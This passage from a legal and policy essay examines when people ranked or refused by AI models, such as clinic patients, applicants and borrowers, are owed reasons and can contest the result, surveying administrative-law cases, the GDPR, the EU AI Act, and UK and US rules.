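So the exception would not cover every part of admissions by model. A university that rejects someone for missing a deadline, lacking a required qualification or failing to send a transcript is not judging her promise, and should be able to tell her exactly what went wrong. The exception could still cover the part of the decision that applicants most want explained, if academics really make that part. EU law is no more generous on this point. In *Innamorati* (1996), the Court of Justice held that a selection board for EU staff gives a candidate adequate reasons by telling him his marks. By that standard, a university could send each applicant only the model's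 score.

Sedley did allow that a decision could be challenged if something extraneous, such as an examiner's dislike of a candidate, had entered the academic judgment. But an applicant who isn't given reasons will seldom discover this, and she can't rerun the university's model to look for it.

### Reasons composed after the decision

Courts distrust reasons that appear late. In *Ermakov* (1996), the English authority on this point, Westminster City Council found a man to be intentionally homeless, which reduced the help it owed him, and gave its reasons in a letter. He began legal proceedings, and five or six months after the letter the council put forward entirely different reasons. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision.

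Lord Justice Hutchison explained why even an honest council shouldn't be able to replace its reasons after someone sues. People need the reasons to understand why they lost and to decide whether to sue. Officials who can replace their reasons later will take less care the first time. Courts would also have to find out whether the new reasons were second thoughts, which would mean cross-examining witnesses and searching through documents. A public body may still correct a slip or clear up an ambiguity, and it may explain more before anyone sues, but late evidence should be "elucidation not fundamental alteration".

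American courts reach a similar result by a different argument. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission thought that earlier court decisions required this. The Supreme Court disagreed, and refused to uphold the order on grounds the Commission could have used but hadn't. Congress had given the judgment to the Commission, so neither the judges nor the Commission's lawyers could make it afterwards. The Commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result for better reasons, and won in 1947. A US agency can therefore change its reasons, but it normally has to make a new decision to do so.

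*Baker* shows that tidying up the reasons for a decision can deprive a person of evidence of bias. The only reasons given for refusing Baker's application were an immigration officer's notes, which linked her mental illness and her several children to the cost of welfare. The Supreme Court of Canada concluded that a reasonable observer would suspect bias. A polished letter written for the court would probably have left out those remarks.

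Nash's case was borderline. Her first letter from the college, in June 2000, discussed only some inconsistencies in the minutes. In October, three days after her lawyers went to court, the head of the college sent a much fuller explanation, although he hadn't sat on the committee. The committee's chairman confirmed in a witness statement that the explanation was accurate. The High Court hesitated considerably but accepted the explanation, because the June letter had obviously left out the main issues, the two sides had already been discussing a fuller statement, and the dispute could affect her degree only slightly.

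The judge listed what a court should consider when a public body gives its reasons late and no statute required them with the decision. The court should ask whether the late reasons are consistent with the original ones, whether they were the reasons of the whole committee, and how likely it is that they were written to defend the result. It should also consider how long the delay was and whether proceedings had begun. Courts examine late reasons more closely when the stakes are high, as in asylum cases, and are more lenient towards people who rarely write decisions.

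Suppose the skin clinic's model ranks the letters on Monday and Mei complains on Thursday. A clerk gives the model her letter and her rank and asks it to explain why she came fifth. Because the clerk has supplied the rank, the model may write reasons to support it, which is the risk the judge described. The clinic can't show that the explanation matches the original reasons if it never recorded any. No one can testify to what the decision-maker thought, as the chairman did in Nash's case, because the explanation comes from a separate run of the model.

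Asking for reasons sooner helps less with a model than with a person. Judges worry about delay because people forget and because a lawsuit gives them a motive to improve their story. Even if a clerk asks a model to explain a ranking five seconds after making it, a model with no record of how it reached the result is still writing reasons for a rank it takes as given.

The outcome may depend on when the clinic made its decision. If it books patients straight from the list, the ranking is the decision and the rationale is written afterwards. If a consultant reads Mei's letter, the proposed order and the rationale before deciding, the rationale can become the consultant's reason if it persuaded her. The clinic would need a timestamped record to prove this, and the consultant would need to have been willing to change the order.

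The clinic could also have the model write its assessment before it gives a rank, and keep the text. This would satisfy *Ermakov* on timing and leave a record to compare with later explanations. Experiments on models would still be needed to find out whether the text describes what produced the rank.

### Can officials adopt reasons that a model wrote?

Lang argued in 2021 that machine learning would make it hard for Canadian authorities to give reasons, because nobody could know why a complex model produced one outcome rather than another. Authorities can now get as many reasons as they want from a language model, but lawyers disagree about whether these satisfy the legal duty.

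Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) make the case for excluding them in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*. They consider American disability insurance, which receives more than two million applications a year. In one year's claims, 36% succeeded initially and 59% eventually, so over 200,000 people probably waited too long for money they were due. Pasquale and Malgieri imagine a tool that scores claims by how closely their wording resembles that of successful claims, and a language model that then writes an opinion to justify each score.

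Pasquale and Malgieri object to having language models draft opinions because the models invent facts and carry hidden biases, and because predicting the next word is not the same as applying law to a person's situation. More capable models may weaken these complaints. But they regard one objection as insuperable: even a flawless draft would be a "misleading post hoc" construct, written to fit a result the score had already produced. They add that writing is part of deciding. A judge who sits down to justify a snap judgment sometimes finds that she can't, and changes her mind. If a model drafts the opinion, she may never notice the problem.

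They would still let the scoring tool grant obviously strong claims quickly and without written reasons, as an emergency measure outside the ordinary legal process, but never let it deny a claim that has passed a low threshold of plausibility. This makes sense for disability payments because one person's grant barely affects anyone else's claim. It works less well in triage. If the clinic gives ten of its twelve appointments to patients the model rates as obvious cases, it has in effect refused most of the other patients, also without giving reasons.

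Pesch thinks an authority can use reasons written by a model if an official meaningfully checks them and agrees. In her example, a model reads a building permit application and drafts a complete decision, and an official checks the draft and then issues, changes or rejects it. If she agrees with the draft, she makes its reasons her own, even if she changes nothing, and the model has only helped her decide faster. Without a meaningful check, the authority has not met its duty to give reasons, because the text doesn't reveal what mattered to the result.

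This is how the law already treats a minister who signs a letter drafted by a civil servant. It also partly answers Pasquale and Malgieri, who mainly object to a system in which one machine explains another and there are no reasons that a person could adopt as their own. But Pesch assumes that the official can tell a good draft from a merely plausible one. The official can do that when a permit is refused because the house would stand too close to the boundary, since she can measure the distance on the plan. A draft explaining why Mei came below Ruth is harder to check, because the facts may support either order and the consultant can't judge the draft without also reading Ruth's letter.

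Pesch expects the draft to save officials much of the work of finding the relevant facts in a long file, but Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, points to an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, that limits this saving. A minister had to consider people's objections to a development near a site that Aboriginal women held sacred, and he relied on a summary. The judges held that assistants could help him, but he had to know what the objections were and apply his own mind to them. They were interpreting one statute, but if courts elsewhere took the same view, the consultant would have to read what Mei wrote about her son, however good the summary.

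Pasquale contrasts this with a plan in Nevada, where a model would draft rulings on unemployment appeals and cut the work on each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the draft if he agreed with it; otherwise he would revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy. A tired referee may therefore sign because it is easier than starting an inquiry. Experts have warned that a court may be unable to replace the referee's findings with its own, even if he took them from the model unread. Pasquale accepts automation for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing licence, if a person is available to hear appeals.

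American agencies may face limits of this kind when they write regulations. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, responds to a plan by the US DOGE Service, a government cost-cutting office, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed a person twelve minutes to review each of the model's proposals and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. Ascher and Lewis argue that existing law requires an agency, at a minimum, to explain how it chose, instructed and tested the model, and why it trusts the results. They argue that officials must also actually deliberate, make some independent effort to consider the comments, and remain open to changing course.

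Their standards cover rules that apply to everyone, and they defer the question of less extreme uses. Still, they expect officials to know how often the model is wrong, whereas an official could meet Pesch's condition by conscientiously checking every draft without knowing this. A hospital that adopted their approach would have to justify its choice of model as well as each letter. Under that approach, the consultant's thirty seconds per patient would be no more adequate than the reviewer's twelve minutes per regulation.

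All of these writers rely on a person thinking about the case, but none can easily prove that the person did. Pesch admits that it will be hard to tell real scrutiny from a quick signature, and that a persuasive draft makes people more inclined to trust the machine. One remedy she mentions is to put occasional errors into the drafts and tell officials to expect them. The clinic could do this with letters it doesn't intend to send, and count the errors its consultant catches. If the consultant approves a test letter explaining that Mei came fifth because she has no dependants, the consultant's signature on real letters is weak evidence that she scrutinised them.

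## Rights to an explanation in data protection and AI legislation

Administrative law applies mostly to public bodies. If a private clinic ranked Ana, or a phone company's software rejected her, she would have to rely on other legislation. In the European Union, she would start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has applied to almost every organisation that uses personal data, from ministries to dentists.

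Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If the decision uses health data, it needs explicit consent or legislation that serves a substantial public interest.

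Under Article 15(1)(h), someone who has faced such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Both articles therefore depend on whether a computer decided alone, and a bank might hope to avoid them by having a clerk give the final approval.

### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it how it had reached her score. It gave her the score and a general description of the method but kept the weights secret. In its view, it had only supplied a number, and the bank had made the decision.

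The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges worried that the customer could otherwise go back and forth between the agency and the bank without getting an answer, because the bank had refused the loan but only the agency could explain the score.

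### Whether a triage rank counts

The GDPR's definition of profiling is wide enough to cover triage ranking. Profiling is any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and the definition lists health among its examples. A model that ranks patients by need evaluates their health, even though a patient's rank, unlike a credit score, depends on who else is waiting.

It is harder to decide whether the clinic draws strongly on the rank. Suppose the model leaves 48 of the 60 patients without an appointment, and the consultant moves one of them up. The other 47 (98%) stay where the model put them, which looks like the bank's practice in *SCHUFA*. But a consultant who carefully read every letter might also agree with a good model 98% of the time, so the clinic would need to show how she reached her view as well as how often she changed the order.

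Whether a person made the decision can also differ between patients on the same list. A consultant who reads only the letters near the cutoff has decided about the thirteenth patient but not about the forty-fifth. The forty-fifth patient would then have the stronger claim to an explanation, because the consultant never read that patient's letter.

The effect on the person must also be significant. Months of delay in diagnosing a suspicious mole should easily qualify, as should losing a university place. A one-week wait before the clinic ranks everyone again is less certain to qualify, and a slow reply about a parcel almost certainly would not.

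A software company that ranks letters on a hospital's instructions is normally a processor under the GDPR, so a patient asks the hospital for an explanation, and the hospital must get any information it needs from the company. SCHUFA, by contrast, was responsible for its scores because it chose its own method and sold the results.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives the fullest account of what a person can demand. A mobile phone company refused to let a woman identified as CK take out or extend a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it.

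CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in an Austrian court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court found that this didn't let her understand how her score was produced.

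That judgment was final, but the company gave CK no further information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough, and CK sued over the council's refusal to act. The explanation she had received was easy to understand but seemed to describe a different result. It included a score and showed her to have very good credit, yet the assessment used for the phone contract had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

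The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earned the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, which would have let her check whether the explanation was true. But those scores belonged to other people, and the company regarded the formula as its property, so the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR requires.

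The Court ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because the preamble mentions one but Article 22 does not. The Court found the right in Article 15(1)(h). Its main reason was that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

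According to the judgment, an explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to tell which of her data the system used. The organisation can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. For a credit profile, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different data, for example, "With two more years at the same address, you would have passed."

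The Court also addressed the conflict between the two assessments. If Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the one it made for the phone company, CK could obtain it under her general right of access to her data. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached that assessment, and could not meet this duty by explaining a different calculation.

The Court rejected Austria's rule that a company can normally refuse a request for access to protect a trade secret. A company that wants to protect its method, or other people's data, must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This could help Ana, whose place depends on Ruth's file. The clinic could show both letters to the authority, which could find the error in Ruth's waiting time without disclosing Ruth's medical history to Ana.

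The judges answered on the assumption that Article 22 applied. They didn't discuss whether losing a €10 phone contract is a significant effect, so the case doesn't settle how small a loss can be and still count as significant.

### What "actually applied" requires of a language model

CK's case shows why an explanation has to be faithful as well as clear. "We gave your data equal weighting" is clear, and a customer could easily have accepted it. The explanation was wrong, but this came to light only because it was inconsistent with the refusal.

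A clinic that asks a model to justify a rank afterwards runs the same risk on a larger scale. For example, the sentence about Mei's son in her individual letter may describe a principle the model never applied.

The Court wants people to understand which of their data the system used. The clinic could reply that it applied a principle, "greatest clinical need first", and has told Mei so, but that principle doesn't identify the data. For a language model, the literal answer is "your whole letter", which is true of every patient and so gives Mei nothing to contest.

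A more defensible letter to Ana might contain only things that the clinic can check:

> We gave the model your doctor's letter and no other information about you. We told it to put the greatest clinical need first. It ranked you third of five, and we had two appointments. We then ran it 50 more times, adding only that you cannot work. You came first or second in 43 of those runs, compared with 6 of 50 runs without that information.

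The clinic can write this letter without looking inside the model, and it can keep a record that supports every sentence. The letter doesn't explain why the model treats work as it does. It also wouldn't help Mei, whose question is about her son, so the clinic would have to run a separate test for her. Still, the letter is closer to what the Court described than a fluent paragraph about clinical priorities would be.

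There may be no explanation of a large model that is both short enough for a patient and accurate enough to satisfy the Court. The Court didn't say what should happen in that case, but it did say that complexity is no excuse for failing to explain. This suggests that a deciding body that can't give an adequate explanation should change its system or have a person make the decision. Vredenburgh takes a similar view, arguing that institutions should give up opaque tools when the stakes are high.

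### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR usually doesn't apply when a person makes the decision. A patient whose consultant carefully reviews the model's list can get a copy of her own data, but she is not entitled to an explanation of the model's logic. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, partly fills this gap.

*Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a person claim an explanation of a decision that an organisation made "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

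Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions than the GDPR does, but may require less explanation of each. The clinic could tell Ana that a model proposed an order, that a consultant approved it, and that the main elements were severity and waiting time. That describes the model's role without explaining why it put her third. Article 86 contains nothing as strong as "actually applied", though courts could read "meaningful" as they did in CK's case. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right, so someone with a GDPR claim would normally use that instead.

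Article 86 covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. Several kinds of triage are on the list:

- triage of patients in emergency healthcare, and the ranking of emergency calls
- admission to schools, universities and vocational training
- decisions by or for public authorities on who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare
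- assessments of whether people are creditworthy

An emergency department that ranks patients with a model and a university that ranks applicants with one are both clearly included. The skin clinic is a borderline case. Its patients were referred by their own doctors, so it isn't doing emergency triage. A public hospital might be deciding who is eligible for healthcare, but it could argue that all sixty patients are eligible and that it is only choosing the order. A private clinic that treats private patients falls outside the item on eligibility for healthcare.

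Some medical software is high-risk because it counts as a medical device or part of one. The Act regulates such products through a different annex, which Article 86 doesn't mention. A hospital could therefore use a heavily regulated tool on patients who have no right to an explanation under the Act. Ordinary customer support isn't in Annex III either.

It is also unclear when people can start using the right. The AI Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the "requirements" for Annex III systems moved to December 2027, while the Act's general start date stayed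 at August 2026.

Article 86 gives the affected person a remedy, and it is in a later chapter than the requirements for the system itself. The European Commission's original proposal postponed only the parts of the Act on classifying high-risk systems, on technical requirements, and on the duties of suppliers and users. If the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, does the same, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But a hospital could object that a right concerning high-risk systems can't operate before the rules that classify them. A patient could reasonably argue that she is already entitled to an explanation, but she can't count on winning that argument before December 2027.

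### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22 banned significant automated decisions unless an exception applied, while the new articles generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

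None of those four safeguards mentions reasons or an explanation. "Information about decisions" could mean a full account of why Ana came third, or a line saying that software had ranked her. British judges may take account of CK's case but don't have to follow it. Ministers can add to the safeguards by regulation, so they could settle how much explanation is required.

The stricter regime still applies to sensitive data, including health data. The clinic may not rank patients by computer alone unless they explicitly consent, or unless a contract or legislation provides a basis and there is a substantial public interest. The restriction applies even if the decision rests only partly on such data. A university that scores applicants on their grades by formula uses no health data, but if it gives a language model their personal statements, some of them will describe depression or a chronic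 illness. The university will then find it hard to prove that this information did not affect the scores.

The right to an explanation again depends on whether a human was involved, and the Act requires the involvement to be "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, interprets this term in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated on 31 March. Under the guidance, a reviewer should assess the decision while it can still be changed, and have the authority to change it. She should understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the result. She should do this for every person, and the organisation should record how she was involved.

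Under the guidance, designing the system, entering the data and spot-checking decisions don't count as human review. A consultant who wrote the model's instructions hasn't thereby reviewed any patient's case. Assessing a random sample of letters and those near the cutoff may be a sensible way to test the model, but every other patient on the list has still had an automated decision. A review could meet all the guidance's criteria without catching many errors.

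The ICO distinguishes rules from judgments, and considers that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. A shop till that rejects certain payment cards is applying a simple rule that a person set, so the person made the decision. But software that reads a prospective tenant's rental history and decides whether she may rent an expensive flat is making a judgment about her.

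On this view, patients ranked by a language model have rights that patients ranked by a very simple formula may lack. If a clinic books people strictly by date of referral, the safeguards might not apply. That is less unfair than it sounds, because anyone who knows her referral date can check such a queue herself. Ana's points formula is harder to classify. A human set the rule that adds two points for each month, but someone or something also has to judge severity. If a model does that, the clinic should assume that the safeguards apply.

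The guidance lists effects on access to medical treatment, education and essential services among those that may be significant, and gives the example of software that freezes a bank account because it suspects fraud. It advises that the same kind of decision may matter much more to some people than to others, and that an organisation that can't reliably tell them apart should protect everyone. A bank that uses a model to rank support messages would be wise to follow this advice, since it can't easily tell which of the customers asking about a frozen account has rent due on Friday.

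### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU may soon amend its own version. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second, wider package, the Digital Omnibus, which would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention a formality.

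The EU's member states have been more cautious. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that seemed to drop the new structure. A later draft from June, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appears to keep the existing wording, which gives people a right not to face such decisions, while accepting the Commission's point about contracts. It adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

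The change would make little difference to public hospitals, which rarely rely on contracts with their patients, and the special limits on health data would remain. Banks, insurers and phone companies would gain most. A customer can now argue that a bank with plenty of staff didn't need to let a computer decide alone, but that argument would fail after the change.

The June draft's changes to access requests could affect Ana more. An organisation could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing her right of access for purposes other than protecting her data. The examples include people who offer to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Ana wants her data to help her get an appointment, and her request should be safe from refusal or a charge because the Court has held that the right of access exists partly to help people correct their data and contest decisions.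 A clinic that wanted to delay could still use the new wording to dispute her motives, but it would have to show reasonable grounds.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, probably in February. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the disputes over cookies and AI training, which have attracted more attention than automated decisions. For now, Article 22 has not changed since CK won her case.

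### Reasons in American law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but for about fifty years it has required specific reasons in lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, "you failed to reach our minimum score" is not an acceptable reason. The official commentary requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, a standard much like the European Court's "actually applied".

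For scoring systems, one method the commentary suggests for finding the reasons is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, and name the factors on which she fell furthest behind. This works well for the skin clinic's formula. Ruth got the last appointment with 9 points (3 for severity and 6 for waiting), while Mei had 5 (3 for severity and 2 for waiting). Mei fell behind only on waiting time, so the clinic would give that as its reason. The reason would be true, but it wouldn't mention her son, because the formula doesn't take him into account.

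A language model doesn't assign points to severity or waiting, so nobody can do this subtraction. The lender would have to find the reasons by experiment, or use the model only to fill in the factors of a formula, as in the mixed design.

California has a broader rule for private companies. Regulations that its privacy agency completed in 2025 cover automated decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Companies that already use such systems must comply from 1 January 2027. People will be able to ask how the system's logic was applied to their information and what the outcome was. But the rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The underlying statute doesn't bind public agencies or most non-profits, and it exempts much medical information, so the rules don't help most hospital patients or university applicants.

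As passed, Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further. If an AI system was a substantial factor in an adverse decision about education, healthcare, credit or certain other matters, the organisation had to state the principal reasons and how far the system had contributed to them. The person could also correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators later postponed the Act's start from February to the end of June 2026, and critics, including the governor who had signed it, pressed for a narrower law. The Act is therefore better evidence of what legislators thought people needed than of the rights people in Colorado have now.

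### Who has a right to an explanation

In the EU and the UK, almost anyone can ask for a copy of their data, and after CK's case that should include any score or rank the organisation has generated about them. Even the customer with the late parcel could find out that software had marked her message "low priority". The table covers the further right to have a result explained. It leaves out administrative law and Colorado, and it assumes that no special statute covers the British patient and applicant.

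| Ranked person | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patient, ranked by a model with no real human check | Yes | Yes, from August 2026 or December 2027 | Information, but not clearly reasons | Usually none |
| Skin clinic patient, ranked by a model and then by a consultant who reads every letter | None | Doubtful | None | None |
| University applicant, where tutors use a model's score but read the file | None, unless they draw strongly on the score | Yes, from the same date | None | Usually none |
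| Loan applicant, refused because of an automated score | Yes | Yes, from the same date | Information, but not clearly reasons | Specific reasons |
| Bank customer, whose account software has frozen | Yes, if the effect is significant | None | Information, but not clearly reasons | Usually none |
| Shop customer, waiting for a reply about a parcel | None | None | None | None |

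## Contesting a decision and changing its outcome

An explanation alone doesn't change a person's rank. If Ana learns that she came third partly because her letter said she could work, she still has to get the clinic to correct the letter and rank her again. She would then be contesting the decision, which means challenging a past decision as wrong to get it corrected.

A rejected university applicant who learns that she needed chemistry may accept the decision, take chemistry and apply again. Changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision next time is called recourse.

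Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a decision and changing its outcome from justification, which concerns whether an institution should be using a model on anyone. A hospital may be justified in using a model that is wrong about a particular patient.

Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the deciding body revoke, review, correct or rerun its decision. They write "information" rather than "explanation" because some useful facts don't explain the decision, such as the fact that the model was very unsure about the person. The information must be compelling enough to trigger a review, but it need not be enough to overturn the decision. A bank statement showing that a shop charged a customer twice would probably do both, while the customer's clear memory of paying in cash might only get the shop to check its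 till.

Someone who contests a decision has to find the error herself, and the deciding body may not want her to find it, while someone who seeks recourse, meaning a way to change the outcome, assumes that the decision was right and that the body's advice is sound. They also need different facts. A job applicant who is told that he would have got an interview if he had been white has strong grounds for a complaint, but he has learned nothing he can change to get an interview.

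Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that a computer decides alone. If a consultant approves the list, she may have corrected the model's mistake or misused a good ranking, so the patient also needs to know what the consultant did.

### What people want when they contest a decision

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observed that American proposals for regulating AI mostly concerned whole systems. They argued for adding an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

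In 2019, Australia proposed contestability as one of eight ethical principles for AI and asked for comments. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed the 65 published responses that discussed the idea in *Conceptualising Contestability*. The respondents disagreed about whether contestability matters in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability, but agreed that it protects individuals. Most pictured it working through the procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as an internal review followed by an ombudsman or a court.

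The respondents also disagreed about what people should be able to contest. The government had proposed covering the "use or output" of an algorithm, and many respondents wanted to add its design, its training data and its effects on whole groups. Several pointed out that an individual can hardly detect such faults, and recommended audits and class actions as well. Most of the responses came from universities and companies, so they are weak evidence of what people subject to these decisions want.

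For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists and so could face this kind of decision. They showed each person a fictional letter from their city warning them about an illegal rental. The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed. It would have triaged reports from neighbours and rental platforms, scoring them so that a small enforcement team could investigate the most likely cases first.

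All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The researchers gave them a list of factors with weights, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous, but it didn't satisfy them. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," said participant P16. Someone who had a licence could send it in, but someone who had never rented out the flat would have to prove that nothing had happened. People began to question the system itself mainly in the second situation.

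The interviewees generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They thought it was unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for their time. The study was small and the letter was fictional, but the complaint about the weights is convincing, because a person can't look up whether her street code's weight should have been +2 instead of +3.87.

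### What makes a decision incorrect

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe contestation mathematically in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They begin with something the deciding body wants to know but can't observe, such as whether a loan applicant will repay a bank or whether a skin clinic's patient has cancer. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The deciding body estimates the probability that *y* is 1 and accepts the person if the estimate is above a cutoff, τ.

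| Decision | Accept the person if | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *y* = 1 | The truth about the person |
| Epistemically correct | *p*(*x*) > τ | The true probability *p*, given the person's true facts *x* |
| Actual | *q*(*x′*) > τ | The model's estimate *q*, given the recorded facts *x′* |

Suppose the skin clinic has plenty of appointments and offers one to everyone with more than a 10% chance of cancer. A man whose chance is 4%, given the facts about him, doesn't get one, and he turns out to have cancer. The refusal was normatively incorrect but epistemically correct, since the clinic accepted that it would miss some cancers when it chose 10%.

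A woman's letter lists no family history of skin cancer, although her mother has had it. The model estimates her chance of having skin cancer at 6%, but with her true history it is 14%. Refusing her was wrong because the decision relied on false information, even if she turns out to be healthy.

The word "normatively" can mislead, because Freiesleben and colleagues compare decisions with the deciding body's own aims, whether or not those aims are good. This comparison is useful in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and a clinic can't easily reject a complaint that relies on its own principles. But someone who thinks the 10% cutoff is too high needs a different argument. Mei also needs one, in part, because whether caring for a disabled son increases her "need" is a question about what the clinic should aim for.

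A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels, which concern possible people whose facts are close to the patient's. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model makes an epistemically incorrect decision about at least one of these people. A model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate is wrong for at least one of them, even if every decision is right. For example, with a cutoff of 10%, a model that estimates 3% instead of 5% is inaccurate, but both estimates lead to refusal.

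### Why a strange explanation may prove little

A counterfactual describes how the outcome would change if a particular fact were different. Many researchers recommend giving people counterfactuals so they can contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual can expose an error without showing that the decision about the person who received it was wrong.

In their example, the model uses one fact, *x*, which lies between 0 and 1. The true probability is equal to *x*, and the cutoff is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. Compare a person at 0.20 with a possible neighbour at 0.26:

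| | *x* | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Her neighbour | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Accept |

The deciding body can truthfully tell a person it refused, "With 0.26 instead of 0.20, we would have accepted you." She may object that she and her neighbour are so similar that they should get the same decision. She is right, but the correct decision is to refuse them both, and the model wrongly accepted her neighbour.

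Another common method, LIME, fits a straight line to the model's estimates near the person to show which facts raise or lower those estimates. In the same example, the line slopes downwards at *x* = 0.6, although a higher *x* should raise the probability. The model's estimates are wrong, yet it correctly accepts everyone with *x* between 0.5 and 0.7.

In German loan records, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom their model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. A larger loan shouldn't be easier to get if nothing else changes. The mistake could equally be refusing the smaller loan or approving the larger one.

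They consider this a very weak signal, since most models make errors somewhere. But by Huang and Grote's lower standard, a result as odd as the one about the loan could justify a review, in which a person would decide whether both requests or neither deserved approval.

Counterfactuals are much stronger evidence of discrimination. If an applicant would have got the interview had he been white, he doesn't need to show that the model misjudged his ability. His complaint is that the employer may not use his race, however predictive it is. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on such ethical grounds, but leave those grounds out of their framework.

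### Three kinds of stronger evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision under the deciding body's own standards. One is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, including the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people.

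Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, of which 60 refuse a woman and 40 accept her. If accepting her is correct, 60 models are wrong. If refusing her is correct, 40 are wrong. A bank that picked one of the models at random therefore had at least a 40% chance of picking one that was wrong about her. In general:

chance of an incorrect decision ≥ the smaller of the share that accept and the share that refuse

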